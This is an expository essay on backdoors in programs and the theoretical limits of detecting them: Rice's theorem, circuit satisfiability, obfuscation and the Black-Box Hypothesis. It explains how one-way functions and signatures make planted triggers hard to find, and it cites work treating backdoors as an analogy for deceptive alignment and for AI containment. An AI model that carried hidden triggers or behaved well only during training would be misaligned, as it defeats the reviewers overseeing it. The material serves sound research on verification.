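# Program obfuscation and the limits of inspecting code for hidden behavior

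## What it means to inspect a program for hidden behavior

A backdoor is behavior that someone plants in a computer program, together with the input or secret key that activates it. Until then, the program does what its users expect. The obvious defense is to read the code. A reviewer may have the complete source code of a program by a stranger, a contractor or an AI system, and want to know whether it does anything besides its stated job. Here, "reviewer" means any procedure, carried out by a person or a machine, for reading a program and judging whether it contains planted behavior.

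Three branches of theoretical computer science bear on whether a reviewer can detect hidden behavior in a program. Computability theory concerns which questions about programs any procedure can answer at all, and complexity theory concerns how much work the answers take. Cryptography uses problems that seem to take too much work to solve as a way to keep secrets. One of its tools is obfuscation, which rewrites a program into another that computes the same function but that nobody can understand.

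### A checker with one secret value

Suppose a bank buys a program that checks payment files and returns "accept" or "reject" for each one. Each file includes a 256-bit reference number, which the sender can choose freely and which doesn't affect whether the payment is valid. The vendor has added one line to the program that accepts any file whose reference number equals a secret value *s*. The program returns the correct verdict on every other file. A file that carries *s* is a trigger, which is a rare input, known to whoever planted the hidden behavior, on which the program departs from its expected behavior.

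Testing will almost certainly not find the hidden behavior. If the vendor drew *s* at random, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷, and a test that misses rules out only one of them. A bank that runs *q* tests with different reference numbers hits *s* with probability *q*/2²⁵⁶. For a trillion tests, that is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Running a trillion tests every second since the Big Bang would raise it to roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸. In *CS 594*, a graduate cryptography course, Block (2026) applies the same counting to a program with two secret conditions and bounds the probability by 2*q*/2^λ for secrets of λ bits.

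The calculation depends on *s* being random. A vendor who chose all zeros or a date would be much easier to catch. Testing on realistic data does not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier and tests the result on data it held back. This test measures average accuracy well but misses misbehavior on inputs that are rare in the data.

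A reviewer who reads the source, on the other hand, finds the hidden behavior at once, because the comparison and the value *s* are both written there. The reviewer can then confirm it by copying *s* into an invalid file and seeing the program accept that file.

The two outcomes differ because the tester and the reviewer have different access to the program. A tester with black-box access can run the program on chosen inputs but cannot see its code. A reviewer with white-box access has its complete description, such as the source code or the weights of a neural network. White-box access makes the difference in this example because the vendor did not try to hide the behavior from someone reading the code, and inspection is harder when a vendor does.

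### Efficient reviewers and negligible chances

A reviewer with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ reference numbers, so most of the limits in this field apply to reviewers whose time is limited. Goldwasser's *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* sets out the convention that a procedure is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the length of its input. The procedure may make random choices. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the length *n* of the secret grows, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/*n*³ is not. Under these definitions, an efficient attacker who repeats an attempt with a negligible chance of success still has only a negligible chance overall.

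These are statements about growth. Goldwasser points out that a function can satisfy the definition of "hard to invert" and still be quite feasible to invert on 512-bit inputs. Engineers decide separately whether 256 bits are enough for a particular scheme, by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would take.

Many of the theorems concern circuits rather than ordinary source code. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) uses the standard definition, in which a circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates and has a fixed number of input bits and output bits. A circuit has no loops and always finishes. If the bank fixes the length of its payment files, an engineer can write the checker as a circuit.

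### Three cryptographic tools

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, no efficient algorithm finds any input with that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplication is the familiar candidate when the inputs are two large primes of similar length. Other products can be easy to split, since any even number is 2 times another whole number.

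The vendor can use such a function to remove *s* from the source. The vendor computes *y* as *f*(*s*), keeps *s* secret, and changes the planted line to accept if *f*(reference number) equals *y*. A reviewer can see the line and the value of *y*, but cannot work out a reference number that satisfies the condition.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage. The output is still very far from random, because a generator that turns 256 bits into 512 can produce at most one in 2²⁵⁶ of the strings of that length. A tester with unlimited time could tell the difference by trying every seed.

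In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The scheme must resist forgery even by an attacker who has already obtained signatures on messages they chose. Goldwasser and colleagues build a backdoor that is triggered by any input carrying a valid signature. The public key is in the code, but neither reading it nor seeing many triggering inputs lets someone make new triggers. For the person planting the backdoor, this is an improvement on the plain checker, where anyone who learns the secret value *s* can use it forever.

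All three tools rest on the assumption that one-way functions exist. Goldwasser reports that secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do, and the same equivalence holds for pseudorandom generators. The phrase "under standard cryptographic assumptions" often refers only to this assumption, though some of the later results need much stronger ones.

### Four tasks that go by the name of detection

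Deciding whether a program is backdoored is a different task from finding the trigger. A reviewer who finds the trigger can confirm the backdoor by running the program on it, but a reviewer can also have good reason to reject a program without being able to find the trigger. In the one-way version of the checker, for example, the reviewer can see a line that a payment checker has no use for, but cannot produce a single file on which the program misbehaves.

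Recognizing a triggering input when it arrives is a separate task, and in this example it is easy. For each incoming file, the bank computes *f* of the reference number and compares the result with *y*. Without the source, it can instead run the program a second time on the same file with a different reference number, and a changed verdict reveals the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) study this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* as a game in which a defender receives a function and one input and must say whether that input is the trigger. ARC's companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, distinguishes "static" detection, which examines the model, from "dynamic" detection, which examines an input when the model is used. ARC is concerned about an AI system that behaves well throughout training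 but badly on rare inputs suggesting that training is over. Even if no one can certify such a system in advance, someone might still catch the bad input when it arrives.

Finally, the bank can skip all of this and make the program safe by overwriting every reference number with a fresh random value before the checker sees the file. A trigger then gets through with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the bank never learns whether there was a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares such defenses to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

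The trick requires knowing what the right answer depends on. It works for the checker because the reference number should not affect the verdict. A vendor could defeat it by hiding the trigger in the amount and the account numbers, because the bank cannot scramble those and still get a useful verdict. The defenses in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* likewise require assumptions about the true function that the model is supposed to compute, though none about the suspect model itself.

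So a theorem that rules out one of these tasks may not rule out the others. For example, with black-box access to the checker, deciding and finding are infeasible, but recognizing and disarming each take one line of code.

### Hard programs, and hard programs that a planter can make

Hardness results for program review come in two strengths. Worst-case hardness means that every efficient reviewer misjudges some programs. It does not imply that anyone can write those programs down, or that they resemble software a vendor would ship. Average-case hardness, in the form that matters here, means that someone planting hidden behavior has an efficient procedure for randomly generating programs on which every efficient reviewer does badly.

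Cryptographers have encountered this gap between worst-case and typical difficulty before. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes an early public-key cryptosystem by Even, Yacobi and Lempel. An attacker who could break it for every key could also solve an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, but an efficient attack broke the system for almost all keys.

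Someone planting hidden behavior in a program needs a way to generate hard problems whose answers they already know. They can do this with a one-way function *f* by picking *s* and computing *y* = *f*(*s*). They know that *s* produces *y*, but anyone given only *y* would find it hard to compute an input that does.

A pseudorandom generator *G* can hide even whether the program has a trigger. Suppose the planted line accepts when *G*(reference number) equals a 512-bit constant *y*. If the vendor computed *y* from a secret seed, the program has a trigger. If the vendor drew *y* at random from all 512-bit strings, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶ no reference number satisfies the condition and the line is dead code. A reviewer who could tell the two programs apart could also tell the generator's output from random strings, which the generator is designed to make infeasible. This holds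 even though the programs take a fraction of a second to make and the suspicious comparison is in full view. The bank can still refuse the program because the line serves no legitimate purpose. Obfuscation would be meant to remove that option by making the comparison unreadable.

Average-case hardness is also a stronger assumption than worst-case hardness. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method for finding them. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe the converse, that P ≠ NP implies one-way functions exist, as a long-standing open question. They review results showing that certain natural kinds of proof cannot establish it unless other widely held conjectures fail. A proof that a review problem is NP-hard is therefore evidence only about its worst cases.

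### Undetectability as a game

Cryptographers use a game to define precisely what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable. An honest procedure produces ordinary programs, and a planting procedure produces backdoored ones. A referee flips a fair coin to choose a procedure, runs it, and gives the resulting program to a reviewer, who must say which procedure produced it. The reviewer's advantage is the probability of saying "backdoored" when the program is backdoored minus the probability of saying it when the program is honest. Blind guessing has advantage 0 and perfect detection has advantage 1. A reviewer with advantage *a* wins the game with probability ½ + *a*/2.

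A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient reviewer has only a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues define this for trained models in two versions: black-box, where the reviewer can only run the model, and white-box, where the reviewer is given the whole model. The plain payment checker passes the black-box test, since *q* runs give an advantage of at most *q*/2²⁵⁶, but it fails the white-box test completely.

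Statistical undetectability removes the limit on the reviewer's computing power. The best advantage any reviewer can achieve then equals the total variation distance between the two procedures' outputs. This distance is half the sum, over all possible programs, of the absolute difference between the two procedures' probabilities of producing that program. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) require this distance to go to zero as the models grow, measuring it on the full description of the model, including all its weights.

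Neither the statistical notion nor the computational one is strictly stronger, because "going to zero" is a weaker condition than "negligible". In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the first layer of the network compresses *n* numbers into *m*, and the distance shrinks roughly as the square root of *m*/*n*. A quick and simple test achieves an advantage of about that size. Their guarantee holds against far more powerful reviewers, but it allows all of them a small advantage that the computational definition would forbid.

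Both definitions depend on which programs count as honest. A signature check stands out in a payment program whose honest versions contain none, but an extra check might go unnoticed in software that already verifies signatures. Any claim that a backdoor is undetectable is therefore relative to a set of honest programs, and a backdoor that is hard to detect among unusual programs may be obvious among ordinary ones.

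Statistical undetectability also changes what the word "backdoor" can mean. If the honest and backdoored procedures produce almost the same programs with almost the same probabilities, then honest programs must nearly always contain the same exploitable inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that their honestly trained networks also contain such inputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find them. The planter's only advantage is knowing where these inputs are, and the program does not contain that knowledge.

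## Rice's theorem: no general detector for all programs

Trying every reference number would eventually expose the bank's backdoor, but only because the payment checker always returns a verdict. Other programs may run forever on some inputs, and a reviewer who is still waiting cannot tell a slow program from one that will never stop. Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral thesis, published as a paper in 1953, that this difficulty extends to questions about what programs compute. Even with unlimited time and memory, no reviewer can answer such a question correctly for every program and always finish.

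### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to programs in any ordinary programming language, running on an idealized computer with unlimited memory. Theorists usually state it for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of such a computer. Each program computes a function, which is undefined on any input where the program never stops. A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) states that every non-trivial semantic property of Turing machines is undecidable, which means that no algorithm always stops and correctly answers, for every program, whether the program has the property.

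Rice's theorem applies to semantic properties, such as "accepts at least one invalid payment file." It does not apply to "contains the constant *s*," which a text search can decide, or to questions about how a program runs. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776. Running it for seven steps answers the question. The theorem covers whether a program ever misbehaves, but not whether someone planted the misbehavior on purpose, since a deliberate backdoor and an honest mistake can compute the same function.

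The proof shows that a perfect backdoor detector would solve the halting problem. This is the problem of deciding, for any program *T* and input *I*, whether *T* eventually stops when it runs on *I*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do it. Suppose that an algorithm *D* could decide whether a program ever accepts an invalid payment file. To find out whether *T* stops on *I*, write a payment checker that works as follows:

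1. If the file's reference number is not zero, return the correct verdict.
2. If the reference number is zero, run *T* on *I*.
3. If that run ever ends, accept the file.

If *T* stops on *I*, the checker accepts every file with reference number zero, including invalid ones. If *T* does not stop, the checker hangs on those files and never accepts an invalid one. So by reading the checker, without running it, *D* could decide whether *T* stops on *I*. No algorithm can decide that for every *T* and *I*, so *D* cannot exist.

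The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property. Suppose a program that never stops on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.) Let *Q* be a program that has the property, and let *P* be a new program that runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result, and then behaves like *Q*. *P* has the property exactly when *T* stops on *I*.

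The impossibility is one-sided. A reviewer can run a suspect checker on more and more files in parallel, giving each file a few more steps every round so that one endless run does not block the others. This search will eventually find an invalid file that the checker accepts if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever and the reviewer never clears the checker.

### Programs that run their own detector

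Fred Cohen applied this reasoning to computer viruses in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a procedure could decide whether any program is a virus. Cohen described a program that runs this procedure on its own code. If the result is "virus", the program does nothing, so it is not a virus. If the result is "not a virus", it infects other programs, so it is a virus. The procedure is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can correctly decide whether every program is a virus.

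Cohen's argument uses a new counterexample for each detector, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches every virus that exists. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), by David Chess and Steve White of IBM, describes a single virus that no detector catches without false alarms. Each copy of the virus contains a subroutine, which it first runs on its own code. If the subroutine returns "true", the copy exits. Otherwise it infects another program and gives the new copy a randomly generated subroutine.

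For any virus detector, someone can write a program that contains the detector as a subroutine and runs it on the program's own code. If the detector flags the program, the program exits without spreading, so it is not a virus and the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector does not flag it, the program spreads and the detector has missed a virus. If false alarms are acceptable, a scanner can catch such programs by flagging every program that analyzes its own code before modifying other files.

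### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs, but it does not rule out settling the question for a particular program, as Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. For example, the halting problem is undecidable in general, but people have solved it for every Turing machine with five states. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and verified the proof with the proof-checking program Coq.

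Any fixed method of proof will still fail on some programs. If every harmless payment checker had a proof in some reliable formal system that it was harmless, a reviewer could search for that proof and for a wrongly accepted file at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed. This procedure would be a perfect detector, which Rice's theorem rules out, so some harmless checkers must have no such proof.

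The theorem also permits detectors that make mistakes in only one direction. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents and gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property. No analysis of arbitrary programs can always finish, catch every agent that could exceed the limit, and pass every agent that could not. A company willing to reject some safe agents could, for example, require that an agent's code have no way to issue refunds except through a company function that refuses amounts over the limit. This rule would reject a harmless agent that issues one-cent refunds by another route, but its programmer could change the code and resubmit it.

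Another way around the theorem is to use a language in which every program halts, such as one where the number of repetitions of each loop is set before the loop starts. Programs limited to such loops compute the primitive recursive functions, and *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that Rice's theorem is false for them. For instance, whether such a program accepts the file of all zeros is a non-trivial semantic question that can be decided by running the program.

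Many other questions remain undecidable in these languages. According to the same paper, one is whether a program gives the same output on every input. A small change to the earlier proof shows that backdoor detection is another. Given a file of length *n*, the checker now runs *T* on *I* for *n* steps. If *T* stops within those steps, the checker accepts the file, and otherwise it returns the correct verdict. This checker always finishes, but it accepts an invalid file of some length exactly when *T* stops on *I*. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) describes an older result about the class of all programs that always halt. For that class, a reviewer who has the code can decide only the properties that a tester with black-box access can decide. Detection becomes decidable if the language also limits input length, because a reviewer can then try every input, although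 there may be far too many to try in practice.

Rice's theorem also does not rule out checking a proof that comes with a program. Suppose a program starts with two positive whole numbers and repeatedly replaces the pair (*a*, *b*) with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*, until the remainder is zero. Its author can prove that it stops by showing that the second number shrinks at every step and cannot fall below zero. A reader can check this in a minute without a general method for deciding whether programs halt. In the same way, a bank could require vendors to attach a proof that the reference number never affects the verdict, and reject any program without one.

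### Applying the theorem to AI

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests an exercise for judging claims about AI, in which students look for commercial systems whose advertised abilities would require deciding a non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding such a property for all programs. No tool can find every backdoor in any code without false alarms, but it may still be possible to prove that one particular system has no backdoor.

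Rice's theorem concerns the functions that programs compute, but an AI agent also interacts with its surroundings. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats the agent's task and all outside randomness as one input, and the full history of the interaction as the output. The theorem then applies to agents in general.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They define containment as blocking the AI's program from running on an input when the run would harm humans, and allowing the run otherwise. They describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program *T* and an input *I*, runs *T* on *I*, and then does something that harms humans. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when *T* stops on *I*, so no algorithm can predict for every *T* and *I* whether it will. They assume that a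 superintelligence could simulate any program on any input, and conclude that containment is impossible to compute.

Undecidability can arise even for a single program. In HaltHarm's case, the undecidable question is which inputs make it harmful. But the definition of containment allows no false alarms. If some are acceptable, an operator could simulate each run in isolation for a million steps and block it unless it finishes harmlessly by then. This would contain HaltHarm, though it would also block some harmless runs that take longer. Alternatively, the operator could let the program run and block the harmful operation when it comes up, without predicting anything. Real harm does not come as a clearly marked instruction, so recognizing it may be very hard, but for reasons other than the halting problem.

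Alfonseca and colleagues also dismiss formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software behaves correctly. They argue that it works only for restricted programs, while a superintelligence would use a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But some programs written in such a language can still be verified. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar leap when it infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. Some questions about such a model's behavior across all possible inputs may be undecidable, but anyone with a copy can still run it on a particular prompt and see what it does.

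Fox argues, against Alfonseca and colleagues, that traits such as intelligence and morality depend partly on how a machine computes. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, even if it gave the same answers as a fast one. Such a trait is not semantic, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly. Fox is right, but the trait may still be undecidable. Fox proves that some non-semantic traits are, and suspects that containment is too. Requiring programs to be fast doesn't make backdoor detection decidable either. The checker that runs *T* for *n* steps on a file of length *n* is fast, and deciding whether such checkers ever misbehave would still solve the halting problem.

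In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies a "judge", a program that returns true or false for each input and output of the model. In their informal proof, which resembles Cohen's, a model runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because reviewers no longer have to check arbitrary programs.

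They also claim that if a system always halts, its other properties become decidable. They show this for a neural network with a fixed input length of *L* bits, where a reviewer can test all 2^*L* inputs. The claim is false for inputs of unlimited length, as the checker that runs *T* for *n* steps shows. A guarantee that an AI agent will eventually stop is therefore not enough, but a fixed limit on its total number of steps is, because it also limits how much input the agent can read. A global step counter, one of the mechanisms Melo and colleagues propose, provides such a limit.

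Their other proposal is a filter that runs the judge on every output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. It works for any model that halts and doesn't require analyzing the model, but it does require a reliable judge. In the bank's case, the judge would have to distinguish valid payment files from invalid ones, and a bank that had such a judge would not need the vendor's checker.

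In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects to Melo and colleagues that an AI able to rewrite itself may become a different system. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate.

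That conclusion does not follow. Suppose a payment checker switches every night between two correct versions with different error messages. It never stops changing, but a reviewer who has verified both versions and the switching rule knows that it will stay safe. The paper's case against using one AI to supervise another has a similar gap. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises, and therefore just as hard to certify. But a supervisor that requires a proof before each change only has to check proofs, which a small, simple program can do. The drawback, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, is that the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

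The same paper proves that for any verifier limited to observing a system's behavior on a finite set of inputs, some changing system passes every check while misbehaving at every stage. The result therefore applies to black-box testers, not to reviewers who can read the program.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues against solving alignment in general but acknowledges that these theorems are worst-case results that do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann also reports a 2026 result by Agarwal on checking whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs. This problem is undecidable for architectures that can express any computation, but decidable, though NP-hard, for feed-forward neural networks, which perform a fixed number of operations on each input.

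## Programs of fixed size: decidable but hard to check

Rice's theorem does not apply to circuits. A reviewer can run a circuit on every possible input, and the complete table of inputs and outputs determines all of the circuit's semantic properties.

The table quickly becomes too large to check, because a circuit with *n* input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs. A payment file of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ different files. Checking a program of fixed size in practice therefore depends on whether a reviewer can do much better than trying every input.

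### Searching for a trigger as a satisfiability problem

Let *C* be the vendor's checker and *S* its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Suppose *S* is also a circuit, and that it returns the correct verdict. A reviewer can join the two into a larger circuit *D*, which feeds the same file to both and outputs 1 exactly when their verdicts differ, meaning the checker has departed from its specification. Deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on at least one input is the circuit satisfiability problem, or Circuit-SAT, and any such input is called a satisfying input.

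A reviewer can rule out some triggers without a full specification of which payments are valid. For example, the bank knows that the reference number should not affect the verdict, so the reviewer can build a circuit that takes the rest of a payment file and two reference numbers, runs *C* with each number, and outputs 1 if the verdicts differ. If this circuit has no satisfying input, no reference number can act as a trigger.

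Circuit-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked efficiently. Here the proof is the trigger, which anyone can check by running the circuit on it. Circuit-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

The search for backdoors is just as hard. For any circuit *E*, one can write a checker that returns the correct verdict on a file when *E* outputs 0 on it and the wrong verdict when *E* outputs 1. This checker misbehaves exactly on the inputs that satisfy *E*, so a reviewer who could always tell whether such checkers ever misbehave could solve Circuit-SAT.

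A method that gives only yes-or-no answers would also be enough to find the trigger. Once the reviewer knows that a bad file exists, they fix the first bit to 0 and ask whether a bad file still exists. If not, the first bit must be 1. Repeating this for each bit of a 1,000-byte file takes 8,000 questions.

Certifying that a checker has no trigger is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has a short proof, which here is a single bad file showing that the checker isn't clean. No known form of short written proof covers every clean circuit. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. A reviewer may do better by questioning a powerful prover, but only if the reviewer has the code. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* points out that with black-box access alone, no exchange of feasible length could convince a reviewer that a function is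 always zero.

### Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

NP-completeness is only a worst-case result. Programs called SAT solvers settle many real instances with huge numbers of variables, and chip designers routinely use them to check that a redesigned circuit computes the same function as the old one. A typical solver tries a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and records the cause of any contradiction so it can avoid repeating it.

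A solver can find the plain payment checker's trigger with almost no search, because the comparison with *s* succeeds only if each bit of the reference number equals the matching bit of *s*. The version that uses a one-way function differs by only one line, but to find its trigger the solver has to invert that function.

Some ways of writing programs make satisfiability easy to check for every program. *Fine-Grained Complexity via Quantum Natural Proofs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of alternatives such as "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and not *d*)". A reader only has to find one alternative that does not contradict itself. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) discusses read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts that examine each input bit at most once along any path.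 The flowchart accepts some input exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the start to "accept", and a computer can check that quickly.

A tester with black-box access to either kind of program still needs about 2ⁿ runs in the worst case. Reading the code therefore helps for these programs, and proving this requires no unproved assumption. A bank could insist on such a format, but many ordinary functions, including multiplication, need enormous read-once flowcharts.

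### The search for a finite Rice's theorem

Theorists have looked for a result about circuits as general as Rice's theorem. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan observed that some non-trivial semantic properties of circuits can be decided efficiently, which rules out the obvious candidate, that none can be. For example, a single run is enough to decide whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zeros input. The same question is undecidable for ordinary programs because a run may never end.

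Borchert and Stephan studied properties that depend only on how many inputs a circuit accepts, meaning how many make it output 1. Hemaspaandra and Rothe report that Borchert and Stephan showed every non-trivial property of this kind to be at least as hard to decide as any problem in UP, the part of NP in which each "yes" has exactly one proof. Some of these properties are harder. Deciding one is coNP-hard if only finitely many counts have the property, as with "accepts no input", and NP-hard if only finitely many counts lack it, as with "accepts at least one input". Hemaspaandra and Rothe strengthened the general result to cover problems in which the number of proofs for each "yes" is at most some fixed number.

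More recent work treats a circuit's output as its next input, so that the circuit moves from one state to the next. Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot (2025), in *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds*, describe a series of theorems about the pattern of transitions between states. The broadest says that a property is NP-hard or coNP-hard to check if a rich logical language can express it, infinitely many patterns have it, and infinitely many lack it. For example, checking whether some state leads to itself is NP-complete, and checking whether every state does is coNP-complete.

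The logical language has no names for particular states, so it cannot express "outputs 0 on the all-zeros input", and Borchert and Stephan's counterexample does not arise. For the same reason, it cannot express most specifications a bank would care about, since these depend on the verdict each file gets.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Barak and colleagues kept all semantic properties but changed which ones count as trivial. For example, a tester can find the output on the all-zeros input by running the circuit once, so reading the circuit gives no real advantage. They conjectured that if an efficient reviewer who reads the circuit can decide a semantic property, then so can an efficient tester who only runs the circuit and knows a bound on its size. Both may make random choices but must be right with probability above 2/3 on every circuit. Later authors named this conjecture the Black-Box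 Hypothesis.

Without time limits, *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* proves a similar result. If a reviewer can confirm a property from a program's code, a tester with only black-box access can confirm it too, given a bound on the program's size. To confirm a property is to eventually answer "yes" if it holds, though the process may run forever if it does not. The tester lists every program up to that size, applies the reviewer's method to all of them, and crosses out any program whose output differs from the black box's. A program that computes the same function as the black box always stays on the list, so once the method has approved every remaining program, the hidden program must have the property too. The list is exponentially long, so this argument does not help an efficient tester.

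The Black-Box Hypothesis would imply that P ≠ NP, because a tester who can only run a circuit needs exponentially many runs to decide whether it is satisfiable. Consider one circuit that outputs 0 on every *n*-bit input, and another of the same size that outputs 1 only on a randomly chosen input *s*. The circuits differ only on *s*, and, as with the payment checker, a tester who makes *q* runs hits *s* with probability at most *q*/2ⁿ. To be right two-thirds of the time about each circuit, the tester must answer "satisfiable" with probability at least 2/3 for the circuit with *s* and at most 1/3 for the other. These probabilities can differ by at most *q*/2ⁿ, so *q* must be at least 2ⁿ/3, which is about 3.9 × 10⁷⁶ runs for 256 input bits.

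Therefore, no efficient tester can decide satisfiability. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient reviewer can decide it from the circuit either. BPP is the class of problems that efficient randomized algorithms can solve with a small chance of error. Since Circuit-SAT is in NP, the hypothesis implies that BPP does not contain all of NP, and hence that P ≠ NP.

A reviewer who sees a plain comparison with *s* can tell these two circuits apart. But a method for deciding satisfiability must work for every circuit that computes either function, including circuits in which *s* appears only as the solution to a hard equation. The hypothesis can therefore be true even if reviewers catch most of the backdoors they encounter.

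### When the reviewer knows where the program came from

Barak and colleagues also considered a weaker version of the reviewer's task, called a promise problem, in which the reviewer has to be right only about circuits from a specified set and may answer anything about the rest. The corresponding version of the hypothesis is false if one-way functions exist. Barak and colleagues constructed circuits with a secret bit. An efficient reviewer can extract the bit by reading any circuit that computes the same function, but an efficient tester, who can only run the circuit, cannot guess it noticeably better than by chance.

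This does not refute the original hypothesis, in which the reviewer must handle every circuit. For example, to decide whether a circuit computes one of these special functions with a secret bit of 1, a reviewer could extract a candidate function, but would then have to check that the circuit agrees with it on every input. That check is coNP-complete in general.

A theorem by Impagliazzo and colleagues suggests that no cleverer method avoids this difficulty. Suppose a property holds for at least one function at every input length, and only for functions with small circuits. Then an efficient method for deciding the property would yield an efficient method for Circuit-SAT that uses a short piece of advice for each input length.

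The assumption about one-way functions may be unnecessary. If BPP contains NP, the promise version is false without it, because satisfiability is then easy to decide from the circuit but still infeasible to decide by running it. Barak and colleagues point out that a refutation assuming only that BPP does not contain NP would therefore show that the promise version is false without any assumption.

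### What a counterexample would imply

Since the hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, proving it is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo and colleagues studied whether disproving it would be hard too. An efficient algorithm for Circuit-SAT would disprove it. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if such an algorithm exists, and they proved this for some kinds of counterexample.

Their method is simplest for the property "accepts an odd number of inputs". A tester has to try nearly every input to decide it, since changing a single output changes the answer. Suppose that a reviewer could decide it efficiently from the circuit. The reviewer could then find out whether a circuit *E* is satisfiable as follows:

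1. Add random constraints to *E* to make *n* new circuits. If *E* is satisfiable, then with probability at least ½, at least one of them accepts exactly one input. If *E* is unsatisfiable, none of them accepts anything. (Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that this works.)
2. Decide for each new circuit whether it accepts an odd number of inputs.
3. If any of them does, *E* is satisfiable. If none does, repeat with new constraints to reduce the chance of error.

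Other properties require a starting function *g* that has a small circuit and is sensitive, meaning that flipping *g*'s output on any one of many inputs changes whether *g* has the property. The reviewer combines each new circuit with *g* so that, if the circuit accepts exactly one input, *g*'s output flips on one random input. If *g* is sensitive at that input, the reviewer's answer changes, which shows that *E* is satisfiable.

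For any non-trivial property that depends only on the number of accepted inputs, some simple *g* is sensitive on at least half of all inputs. A counterexample of this kind would therefore give polynomial-size circuits for Circuit-SAT, and so for every problem in NP. If *g* is sensitive on fewer inputs, but still exponentially many, the method gives only subexponential-size circuits, which are smaller than 2^(ε*n*) for every fixed ε > 0 once *n* is large enough.

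In 2017, there was reason to doubt that such counterexamples exist, because even the subexponential result would disprove a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes time 2^(α*n*) for some α > 0. According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), most researchers believed it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted it.

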